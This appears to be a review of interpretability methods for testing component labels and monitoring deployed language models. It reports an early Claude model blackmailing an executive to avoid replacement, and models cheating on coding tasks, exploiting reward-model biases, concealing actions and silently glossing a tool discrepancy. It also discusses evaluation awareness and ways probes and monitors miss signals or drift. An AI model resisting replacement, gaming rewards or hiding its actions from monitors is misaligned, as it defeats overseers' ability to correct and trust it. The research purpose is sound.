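Removing any large set of components does some damage, so researchers compare the effect of removing a group with the effect of removing random groups. The random groups should match the original in size, layer and activation strength. Zeroing an activation of 10 changes the residual stream more than zeroing an activation of 0.1, so if activation strength isn't matched, a group selected for strong responses will tend to look important whatever its function.

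The number of random groups also matters because it limits how small the p-value can be. If $r$ out of $N$ random groups do at least as much harm as the real one, the p-value is $(r+1)/(N+1)$. With 15 random groups, the p-value for a single model can't fall below 1/16, or about 6%.

Some groups do no better than random groups of the same size. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reproduced the naming errors of people with aphasia by disturbing a model's units. Random sets of units matched those errors as well as sets of the same size chosen with a localizer, at least in the pooled patient data. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), targeted ablation did more damage than random ablation of the same size. But damage grew steadily with the number of components removed under both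 targeted and random ablation, so a steady increase is no evidence for a label.

Ablating a component can do far more harm than ablating others, even if the component doesn't have the function that the harm suggests. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) studies a small network that repeats words. Ablating its unit 49 raised the error rate to as much as 80%, for both real and made-up words. "Stores words" would be a poor label for this unit, because the errors came from the network ending its output too early. Examining the kind of error helps avoid such mislabeling, as does testing several functions. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tests for a battery of symptoms and finds that damaging attention blocks produces a different symptom profile from damaging feed-forward blocks.

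When removing a group of parameters severely damages a model, it is hard to tell whether the group has the specific function its label claims. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing a core set of parameters made a model much worse at predicting text. The model's activations also became less useful for predicting brain recordings, but that could have been a side effect of the general damage. The paper proposes comparing ablations that remove different parameters but harm text prediction equally.

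### One selective deficit and two opposite ones

Suppose that an investigator ablates two groups and tests the model on two tasks. The intact model scores 95% on closing brackets and 90% on recalling capital cities. These results are invented:

| | Closing brackets | Recalling capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Group A ablated | 94% | 55% |
| Group B ablated | 60% | 89% |

The first row alone doesn't establish that group A serves recall, because recalling capitals may be the more fragile task. Suppose both tasks draw on one general resource, such as the overall quality of the residual stream, and that closing brackets needs 40% of it while recalling capitals needs 80%. If ablating group A leaves 70%, the model will still close brackets but struggle to recall capitals. Any other ablation that did as much general damage would have the same effect.

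This explanation can't account for both rows. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the amounts of the resource left after each ablation, and assume that more of it never makes either task worse. The model closes more brackets without A than without B, so $c_A > c_B$. But it recalls fewer capitals without A than without B, so $c_A < c_B$, which contradicts the first inequality.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) uses the same reasoning in research on conscious perception. Schmidt and Biafora add that a double dissociation doesn't require showing that either measure stays at zero, which is hard to do. Likewise, the argument above would still work if ablating group B had lowered recall to 80%.

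A double dissociation doesn't prove that the network has two separate modules. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the long dispute over whether this inference already assumes that the brain is modular, and *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that distributed networks can also produce double dissociations. In *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, researchers reproduced a double dissociation with a memory model that has no verbal or spatial modules, mainly by assuming that the tasks encode different features. The result in the table supports the claim that recall depends more on A and bracket closing more on B, but the two groups could still overlap.

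Networks often don't show a double dissociation. Ablating single units in the word-repetition network produced only a single dissociation. *Component-Level Lesioning* had difficulty separating two kinds of language impairment in a dense model, but separated them more clearly in a mixture-of-experts model. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies the double dissociation test to subspaces, which may suit functions spread over many neurons.

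### Sufficiency and amplification

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a group. To test whether the group is sufficient, an experimenter runs the network on an input that doesn't require the function and inserts the group's activations from an input that does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls these two tests noising and denoising. Both are needed because a group can pass one and fail the other. If two groups are duplicates, each is sufficient but not necessary, and the reverse is true if they need each other. A group that passes the sufficiency test may also perform only a small part of the function, such as supplying the name of a country before later layers look up the capital.

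Amplification is a strong test only if the investigator predicts a particular change, because almost any large change to the activations will alter the output somehow. Amplifying one of Deng and colleagues' groups for countries had a more specific effect, making the model answer about the country in the group's label.

Predictions can be numerical too. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied neurons that carry much of a model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They set these neurons to different strengths and measured how the contributions of later components changed. For each component, they fitted a straight line to its contribution at three strengths and used it to predict the contribution at two strengths in between. The median error was at most 9% of the component's range of response. When they pushed the neurons well past their values for the opposite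 verdict, the responses levelled off, so a failed prediction at extreme strength is only weak evidence against a label.

### What replaces the removed activation

The result of an ablation can depend on whether the experimenter replaces an activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input, which is called resampling. Ahmad and colleagues put all of these on one scale. They take a true statement and a false one that are otherwise alike. Let $a$ and $a'$ be a component's activations on the two, and let $m$ be the midpoint between them. Replacing $a$ with the value $v$ is then a dose of

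$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives the component its activation from the false statement. Suppose, for example, that $a = 6$ and $a' = 4$. Setting the component to 5 is a dose of 0, but setting it to zero is a dose of −5, which is far from its activation on either statement. Such a value may never have occurred in training, so the network's output can get worse for reasons unrelated to truth. If the component's activations are 1 and −1, however, zero is the midpoint, so setting the component to zero is a dose of 0.

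Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons for which zeroing and resampling give completely conflicting results. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for the effect of zeroing them and measured the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the alternative. Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. The result held for rephrased questions, and zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

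Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. Replacing them with their average over other questions had no effect either. The activations barely differed between questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, not information about a particular capital.

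The neurons may still have a function, such as handling the two-option format that all the questions shared. Neurons with that function would be active on every question, so exchanging their activations between questions would leave it intact. The replacement activations should come from inputs that don't require the function in the label. Questions about other capitals are suitable for testing "knows the capital of France", but testing "handles multiple choice" requires text without options.

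### When other components compensate

Removing a group can also have little effect even when the group matters. The best-known case is in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help produce the correct name, but removing all three only lowers the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate.

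The paper that mapped this circuit reported the backup heads in 2023. The same year, McGrath and colleagues described later layers making up for ablated ones, which they called the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda concluded that such self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Researchers have since found better ways to detect it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure the effect of ablating each head twice, first in the intact network and then after removing the main group $S$:

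$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}.$$

A backup head scores high because it starts to matter once the main group is removed. This score ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an accuracy of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a random one. The best score measured on the intact network reached 0.67.

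Gong and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that any equally damaging ablation would reveal the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the main group in how much harm their removal did, how much it changed the output, and how deep the heads were in the network. When they removed these sets instead of the main group, the accuracy was about 0.40.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that self-repair involves components switching on. A component that switched on would contribute a constant amount until the damage reached some level, then contribute more. Instead, 68 of the 81 later components they tested changed in proportion to the damage. Of those 68, 52 already counteracted the main signal in the intact network, so weakening the signal also weakened their counteracting effect. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's name circuit also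 counteracted the main signal.

Both explanations may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the contribution of heads that suppress the answer fell towards zero. Compensation also happens in undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct earlier ones during normal processing, several times on nearly every token.

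An experimenter can measure a group's direct contribution by ablating it while holding the later components at their original activations. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads their method had selected, the margin fell sharply. Ordinary ablation, which lets the later components respond, is still the right test of whether the model can work without the group.

Removing one redundant member of a group can have little effect because the others do the same job, so the experimenter should conclude that a group fails the ablation test only after removing all its members together.

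### How much of a group does the work

Yavuz's second experiment started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. Removing the group lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons. This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons do, or whether removing other neurons could have the same effect.

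Yavuz looked for similar effects in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, but didn't test those 18 neurons. He used questions that take two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from asking only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

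After this replacement, the models preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that the full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer contained one to eight neurons, depending on the model and question.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, existing in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. When a model is close to changing its answer, many different small changes to its neurons are each enough to flip it, so such pairs don't necessarily point to separate mechanisms. This comparison is exploratory. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results,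 and the same questions often appear for more than one model.

These groups were more specific than the one for capitals. The replacement typically lowered the margin by 152% to 189% on their own question, enough to reverse the model's preference, but by only 9% to 18% on other two-step questions. The groups also worked on rephrased questions. This time, zeroing and resampling also gave similar results, each lowering the margin by a little over 130% in Qwen3-1.7B for a separate group that Yavuz had selected by zeroing.

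Part of the effect was still general disruption, because copying activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85% to 92%. The experiment also used only one random group per question, and choosing neurons largely for their individual effects could miss those that matter only in combination.

### Networks whose answer is known

Researchers cannot check a test's result against a known answer in an ordinary language model, so they also try their methods on systems whose functions they already know.

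Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two modules of 100 neurons each. Each module saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The modules only needed to tell each other whether their digit was odd or even, so each could specialise in reading its own. The researchers varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules, which determines the modularity score:

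$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

With two equal modules, $Q$ can't exceed 0.5. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small output layer to read each digit from a module, located the weights most useful for each digit, and checked whether a module's activity stayed similar when only the other digit changed. The retraining and activity measures began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the modules. The weight measure rose earlier, but not substantially until $Q$ was around 0.4. At $Q = 0.35$, the modules could have almost no specialisation.

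Clusters of connections therefore need a separate test of function. The threshold may be less extreme in other networks, because these modules had to exchange only one bit, which takes very few connections.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a network from 24 components with known roles. Three are critical, and five have little or no effect. Three pairs are redundant, so either member is enough, and three pairs are complementary, so both members must work. In the last two pairs, an inactive standby can replace a working component, but only if the experimenter substitutes it.

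Ablating components one at a time ranked the critical ones perfectly, but so did the size of their weights and gradients, which makes finding critical components an easy test. Adding up single ablations was no better than chance at finding redundant pairs. Tomaszewski then ablated 56 of the 276 possible pairs and trained a model to predict the effects of the others. It correctly predicted that the members of a redundant pair do more harm together than separately in 58 of 60 cases, but it predicted the opposite pattern for complementary pairs only 18% of the time. Tomaszewski had confirmed when building each network that ablating a complementary pair directly shows this pattern, so the failure was in predicting untested pairs. That failure matters because a network with 20,000 components has about 200 million pairs.

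Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a known difference. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. Without such a positive control, a failure to find separate groups might only mean that the method is insensitive.

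Besides deleting transistors, Jonas and Kording tried several other neuroscience methods on their simulated games processor. Some of these recovered something real:

- Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns revealed the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.
- Predicting one region's activity from another's past correctly showed that the registers, which hold data, affect the accumulator, which holds results.
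- Clustering transistors by their connections separated out those that store information from one clock cycle to the next.

Other findings were misleading. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel, though none of the five examined had a direct role in setting it. The method that found the registers' influence on the accumulator missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in one game. The average activity of different regions had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

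Jonas and Kording conclude that even the correct results did little to explain how the processor works. The clock and memory signal results are more encouraging for measuring activity, because the method found real functions. However, the researchers could name the patterns only by comparing them with 25 signals they already knew, so someone without that list could not have labeled them reliably.

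### A checklist for published claims

- Does the study claim that the group responds to the function, that the output needs the group, or that the group is sufficient? Does the experiment test that claim?
- Did the investigators use new examples, including some that present the function in a different form?
- How many random groups did they ablate, and did those match the real group in size, layer and activation strength?
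- What did they put in place of the removed activations? Did it come from inputs that don't require the function, and did another replacement give the same result?
- Did they remove the whole group at once and check whether other components compensated?
- Which other functions did they test, and were those at least as easy to disrupt?
- Does ablating some other group produce the opposite pattern of harm?
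- How close was the intact model to changing its answer, and could a smaller or different group have changed it too?
- If they amplified the group, did they state the expected effect in advance and keep the activations within their natural range?
- Has the method found the right groups in a network whose functions were already known?

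## Measuring a model in use

Unlike an investigator testing a group, a company measuring a function while the public uses its model can't choose the inputs and doesn't know which of them require the function. Nobody labels the conversations, and some prompts contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. The functions most worth watching for, such as helping with a cyberattack, may come up in one turn out of 100,000 (a turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model). Updating the model can also shift the readings, even if the measuring method stays the same.

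Most of the reliability evidence below comes from work on probes, because researchers have studied them more than group scores under these conditions. Like a group score, a probe turns activations into a number and compares it with a threshold, so group scores probably share the main weaknesses of probes.

### What the laboratories read

Developers often publish a system card, a report on a new model's capabilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE latents among the tools it used to investigate the model's behaviour. There were far too many latents to read one by one, so Anthropic used contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant ones, as Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) mention in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. This is much like applying a localizer to latents.

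The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes an alignment assessment. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of it, an automated pipeline found latents for concepts such as deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). It then used them to screen transcripts it sampled periodically during the later stages of training. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists latents such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The transcripts came from training rather than from users, but they posed much the same problem of too much text and no labels.

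With emotion vectors, researchers score single directions instead of groups. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how researchers built these vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion, and recorded its activations as it read the stories back. Each emotion's characteristic activation pattern became its vector. In one check, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only the number in the prompt changed.

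The researchers also tested the vectors by using them to steer the model. In one set of scenarios, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and did so 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised that rate, while steering towards "calm" lowered it. Steering had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks with no honest solution. When steered towards "desperate", the model sometimes cheated while reasoning in a composed, methodical way, so a person reading only the text would have seen no sign of desperation.

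Anthropic suggests that the desperation score could be used for monitoring, where a spike would prompt closer scrutiny of the model's output. The steering tests only partly support this use. Artificially raising the score changed the model's behaviour, but a monitor's usefulness depends on how often a naturally high score precedes bad behaviour and how often it is a false alarm.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, argues that emotion vectors could miss some dangerous behaviour. In the Mythos Preview card, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, yet desperation, a negative emotion, rose before reward hacking. Peiris suggests that the vectors may capture only part of a richer representation of the situation, such as having few options left. The card also describes episodes in which the model concealed its actions,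 but it reports SAE latents and verbal descriptions of activations for these, not emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors had not changed in those episodes while the concealment latents were active, a monitor that relied on emotion vectors would have missed the concealment. People outside Anthropic can't check this from the card, so it seems unwise to rely on emotion vectors alone.

The verbal descriptions come from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train an NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction, so an NLA needs no list of functions. The trained pairs recovered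 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. However, an NLA doesn't produce an activity score unless somebody grades its texts.

| Method | What it scores | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Latents chosen with contrastive prompts | A group | Investigating Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Latents chosen by concept | Single latents, or a group if someone combines their readings | Training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview |
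| Turn-averaged SAE | Single latents, each with its own direction | Chat data for an open model |
| Emotion vectors | One direction per emotion | Behavioural tests of Claude models |
| NLA | Neither, since it describes a whole activation vector | Pre-release audits, with some real traffic for comparison |
| Linear probe | One direction | Many research models |
| Gemini probes | Usually several learned directions, after a small neural network | Research that informed the probes on user-facing Gemini |

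### Which layers and tokens to record

Recording every component at every token of every conversation would take an enormous amount of storage, so investigators usually record only one or two layers. The SAE for Mythos Preview read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

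Measuring at the wrong layer can miss a function. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. An NLA for a layer just before the midpoint produced texts about reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through produced texts that mentioned some of the particular biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but not the reward model behind them. Several layers are therefore worth testing on constructed examples before choosing which one to record.

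The recording should include the reply as well as the prompt, since activity may diverge only once the model begins to answer, as it did among gpt-oss-20b's experts. Single token positions can also be informative. In the altered Haiku model, for example, descriptions mentioned reward-model bias most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

Adding up the activations of a group takes little computation at each token, but an NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so they sample. If a function is active on a fraction $f$ of the tokens, a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them with probability

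$$1 - (1 - f)^{50}.$$

A random sample of 50 tokens has about a 39% chance of including at least one on which a function is active if the function is active on 1% of tokens, and about a 5% chance if it is active on 0.1%. Random sampling therefore suits functions that stay active throughout a reply, but is poor at catching brief ones.

Investigators should also store the model's exact input and output tokens, because running the same prompt again may produce a different reply. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the number format and on how many requests they process together (the batch size). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for three open models. At the end of the prompt, where both runs had the same input, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed. During generation, rounding could change which of two almost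 equally likely tokens the model chose. With a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size made the two runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases.

Where the tokens had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where they still matched. The instability therefore came from the probes' input rather than the probes themselves. Average accuracy hides much of this because changes in opposite directions cancel. If ten verdicts go from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, 18 have changed but the number of correct verdicts has fallen by only two. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often two runs agree on each example, along with the batch size and number format.

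### Evaluation awareness in tests and in real use

Developers want to know whether a model represents a safety test as a test, because it may behave differently in a test than with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to compare tests with real use in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model check whether the description referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

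This method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and more than 5% of the transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

The researchers treated the 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate just above 5% on an evaluation therefore isn't clearly different from the rate in real use. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had picked up the topic rather than any sign that the model classified the conversation as a test.

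Two further experiments support the result. Steering towards evaluation awareness increased the number of flags on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering away from it reduced them. When the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, flag rates fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise.

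The rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly the model "believes" it is in a test. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rates without any change in the model. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. Its replies were thousands of tokens long and the suspicion took up only a small part of them, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed it.

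### Summarising a turn

Even a single layer produces more readings than anyone can look through. If an SAE has 50 active latents at each token, to use an invented figure, a reply of 500 tokens yields 25,000 activations. Many of them concern syntax or the choice of particular words. Der and colleagues tried averaging first. They took the mean of the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn,

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t,$$

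and trained an SAE to reconstruct that mean. The whole turn then has about as many active latents as a single token had before.

They compared this turn-averaged SAE with an ordinary one on the middle layer of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned arithmetic and digits, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what a reviewer would want to know.

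Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both sets of latents over many turns. Using the turn-averaged latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% using ordinary latents and 10% by guessing. But it chose the turn-averaged latents as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. These results are compatible, because an ordinary latent for an unusual phrase can easily identify a turn without describing what happened in it. Der and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and both measures depend on one language model's judgement.

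Averaging works badly for something that happens briefly in a long text. Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short texts, then tested them on prompts padded with large amounts of code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmful short prompts missed |
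|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Highest single tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

All four probes looked usable on short prompts. On long prompts, the probes that averaged across tokens missed nearly every harmful request, and those that used the highest single-token scores flagged almost half of the harmless prompts, because the maximum rises with prompt length. A probe that used weighted averages over ten-token windows was a good compromise, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for further experiments. Training a probe on long prompts also worked but required 22 times the resources.

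Investigators have to make the same choice of summary for a group score. They should test whichever summary they choose on texts as long as those in the real traffic.

### Setting a threshold on ordinary traffic

Without labels, an investigator usually finds the normal range of scores by scoring a large sample of ordinary turns, then sets the threshold so that only a small fraction of them exceed it. The ordinary turns should match the monitored ones in length and kind. This method assumes that the function is rare. If 5% of turns call for the function, a threshold that flags 1% of turns will miss at least four-fifths of those that do.

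The acceptable fraction depends on how many flags somebody can deal with. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million turns, and 100 of them truly involve the function. The monitor has a recall of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of true cases, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one in a thousand of the other turns. The number of flags is

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}900 \approx 80 + 10{,}000 = 10{,}080.$$

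Only 80 of the flags are correct, or about 0.8%, even though the monitor is right on 99.9% of harmless turns. At the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 8 in a million for half of the flags to be correct.

Setting such a strict threshold takes a lot of traffic. A 0.1% threshold depends on the single highest score if it is set from 1,000 ordinary turns, but on the top 100 scores if it is set from 100,000, which makes it much steadier. At 8 in a million, even a million turns would leave only eight above the threshold, and at the true rate in this example, about ten turns in that sample would be real cases.

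Recall is harder to measure. The monitor in the example misses 20 cases among nearly 10 million unflagged turns, so a reviewer sampling those turns at random would have to read about 500,000 to find one. In practice, investigators estimate recall from examples they have written or collected, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those examples resemble real cases.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on everyday prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about computer security a weight of 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on everyday prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. These weights are reasonable when nearly all traffic is harmless, but they depend on a judgement about how much each kind of error matters,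 which can't be derived from the activations.

Real traffic may also differ from the sample used to choose the threshold. To allow for this, Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on everyday prompts unrelated to programming and tested them on programming prompts. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of the short programming prompts. At that rate, 10 million turns would produce about 70,000 false alarms.

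### What to do with a flag

When fewer than 1% of flags are right, a flag justifies a closer look but not a conclusion about the user or the model. The first part of that closer look can be automated. Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and a language model checks the rest. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Such combinations could also outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

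When true cases are extremely rare, the language model can also check the flagged turns. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true cases among the 10,080 flags and wrongly confirms 1% of the rest. That leaves 72 true cases and 100 false ones, so about 42% of the remaining flags are right, and the language model has processed only 0.1% of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. A harmless lesson on computer security could easily be wrongly flagged by both checks, and the real figure would then be lower.

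A person reviewing what remains should look at where in the text the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the audit of Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to work out a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not in the tokens leading up to it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A second method, attribution graphs, supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out its own answer before it called the tool.

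NLA descriptions can help a reviewer form such hypotheses, but they contain false details. For example, a description might name a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true. Reviewers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they need a separate test, such as steering or ablation, to check claims about what the model represents.

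In the system card covering Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware" that some of its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. An active latent alone would support a narrower claim, that the model represents the action as transgressive while carrying it out.

### When to recalibrate

A threshold applies to one version of a model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They made 18 comparisons with publicly released models.

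The first nine updates mostly replaced a base model with the version trained to follow instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of these, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The other nine mostly replaced one instruction-following version with another. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. Prompt formatting also differed between the two sets, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference.

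The AUROC, a common measure of a probe's quality, never changed by more than 0.0058, too little to serve as a warning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends only on how the prompts are ranked. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but many harmless prompts may now be above the threshold.

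The case where the false alarm rate fell is more worrying, because the monitor can look as if it has improved. After Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, false alarms dropped to about a twentieth of their former rate, but recall also fell from 74% to 37%.

Shire and Kim propose a check that needs no new labels. The company keeps a set of harmless prompts and scores them again after each update. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same after it, and $T$ the threshold. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the false-positive rate has changed by a factor of about

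$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value exceeds $z$. As an invented example, let the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1%. If the update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the threshold flags about 4.8%, and $G$ is about 4.8.

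The check raises an alarm when $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across many layers of the models in the first set of comparisons, it caught 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on a drop in AUROC caught 2%. The check correctly passed 90% of the remaining cases.

Resetting the threshold using the updated model's scores on the stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine of the first comparisons. Measuring recall still requires labelled harmful prompts, because the harmless ones contain no information about it.

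For a group score, the investigator would also recompute each component's baseline mean and standard deviation. If the update was large, an SAE trained on the old model may no longer reconstruct the new activations well, and the investigator needs to repeat the tests of the group's label. Recalibration also makes sense when the traffic changes, for instance if the company starts accepting much longer prompts.

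Moving to an entirely different model is harder, since neuron 500 in one model has nothing to do with neuron 500 in another. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each text through its relation to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. For each model, they join the activations from all its layers into one long vector $g(x)$ for a text $x$, then calculate its angle to the vector for each anchor $a_j$:

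$$r_j(x) = \arccos \frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\, \lVert g(a_j) \rVert}.$$

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on one model's lists can then work on another model's lists without labels for the new model.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance achieved by a probe trained on the new model itself, but the results varied widely between tasks. When the probes had to predict the correct answer to two-choice questions, AUROC barely changed on the general-knowledge exam MMLU (96.2% to 95.9%). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell from 89.1% to 72.5%, so the probes kept only about 58% of the AUROC above chance. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer can fail even when the new model's own activations clearly contain the information.

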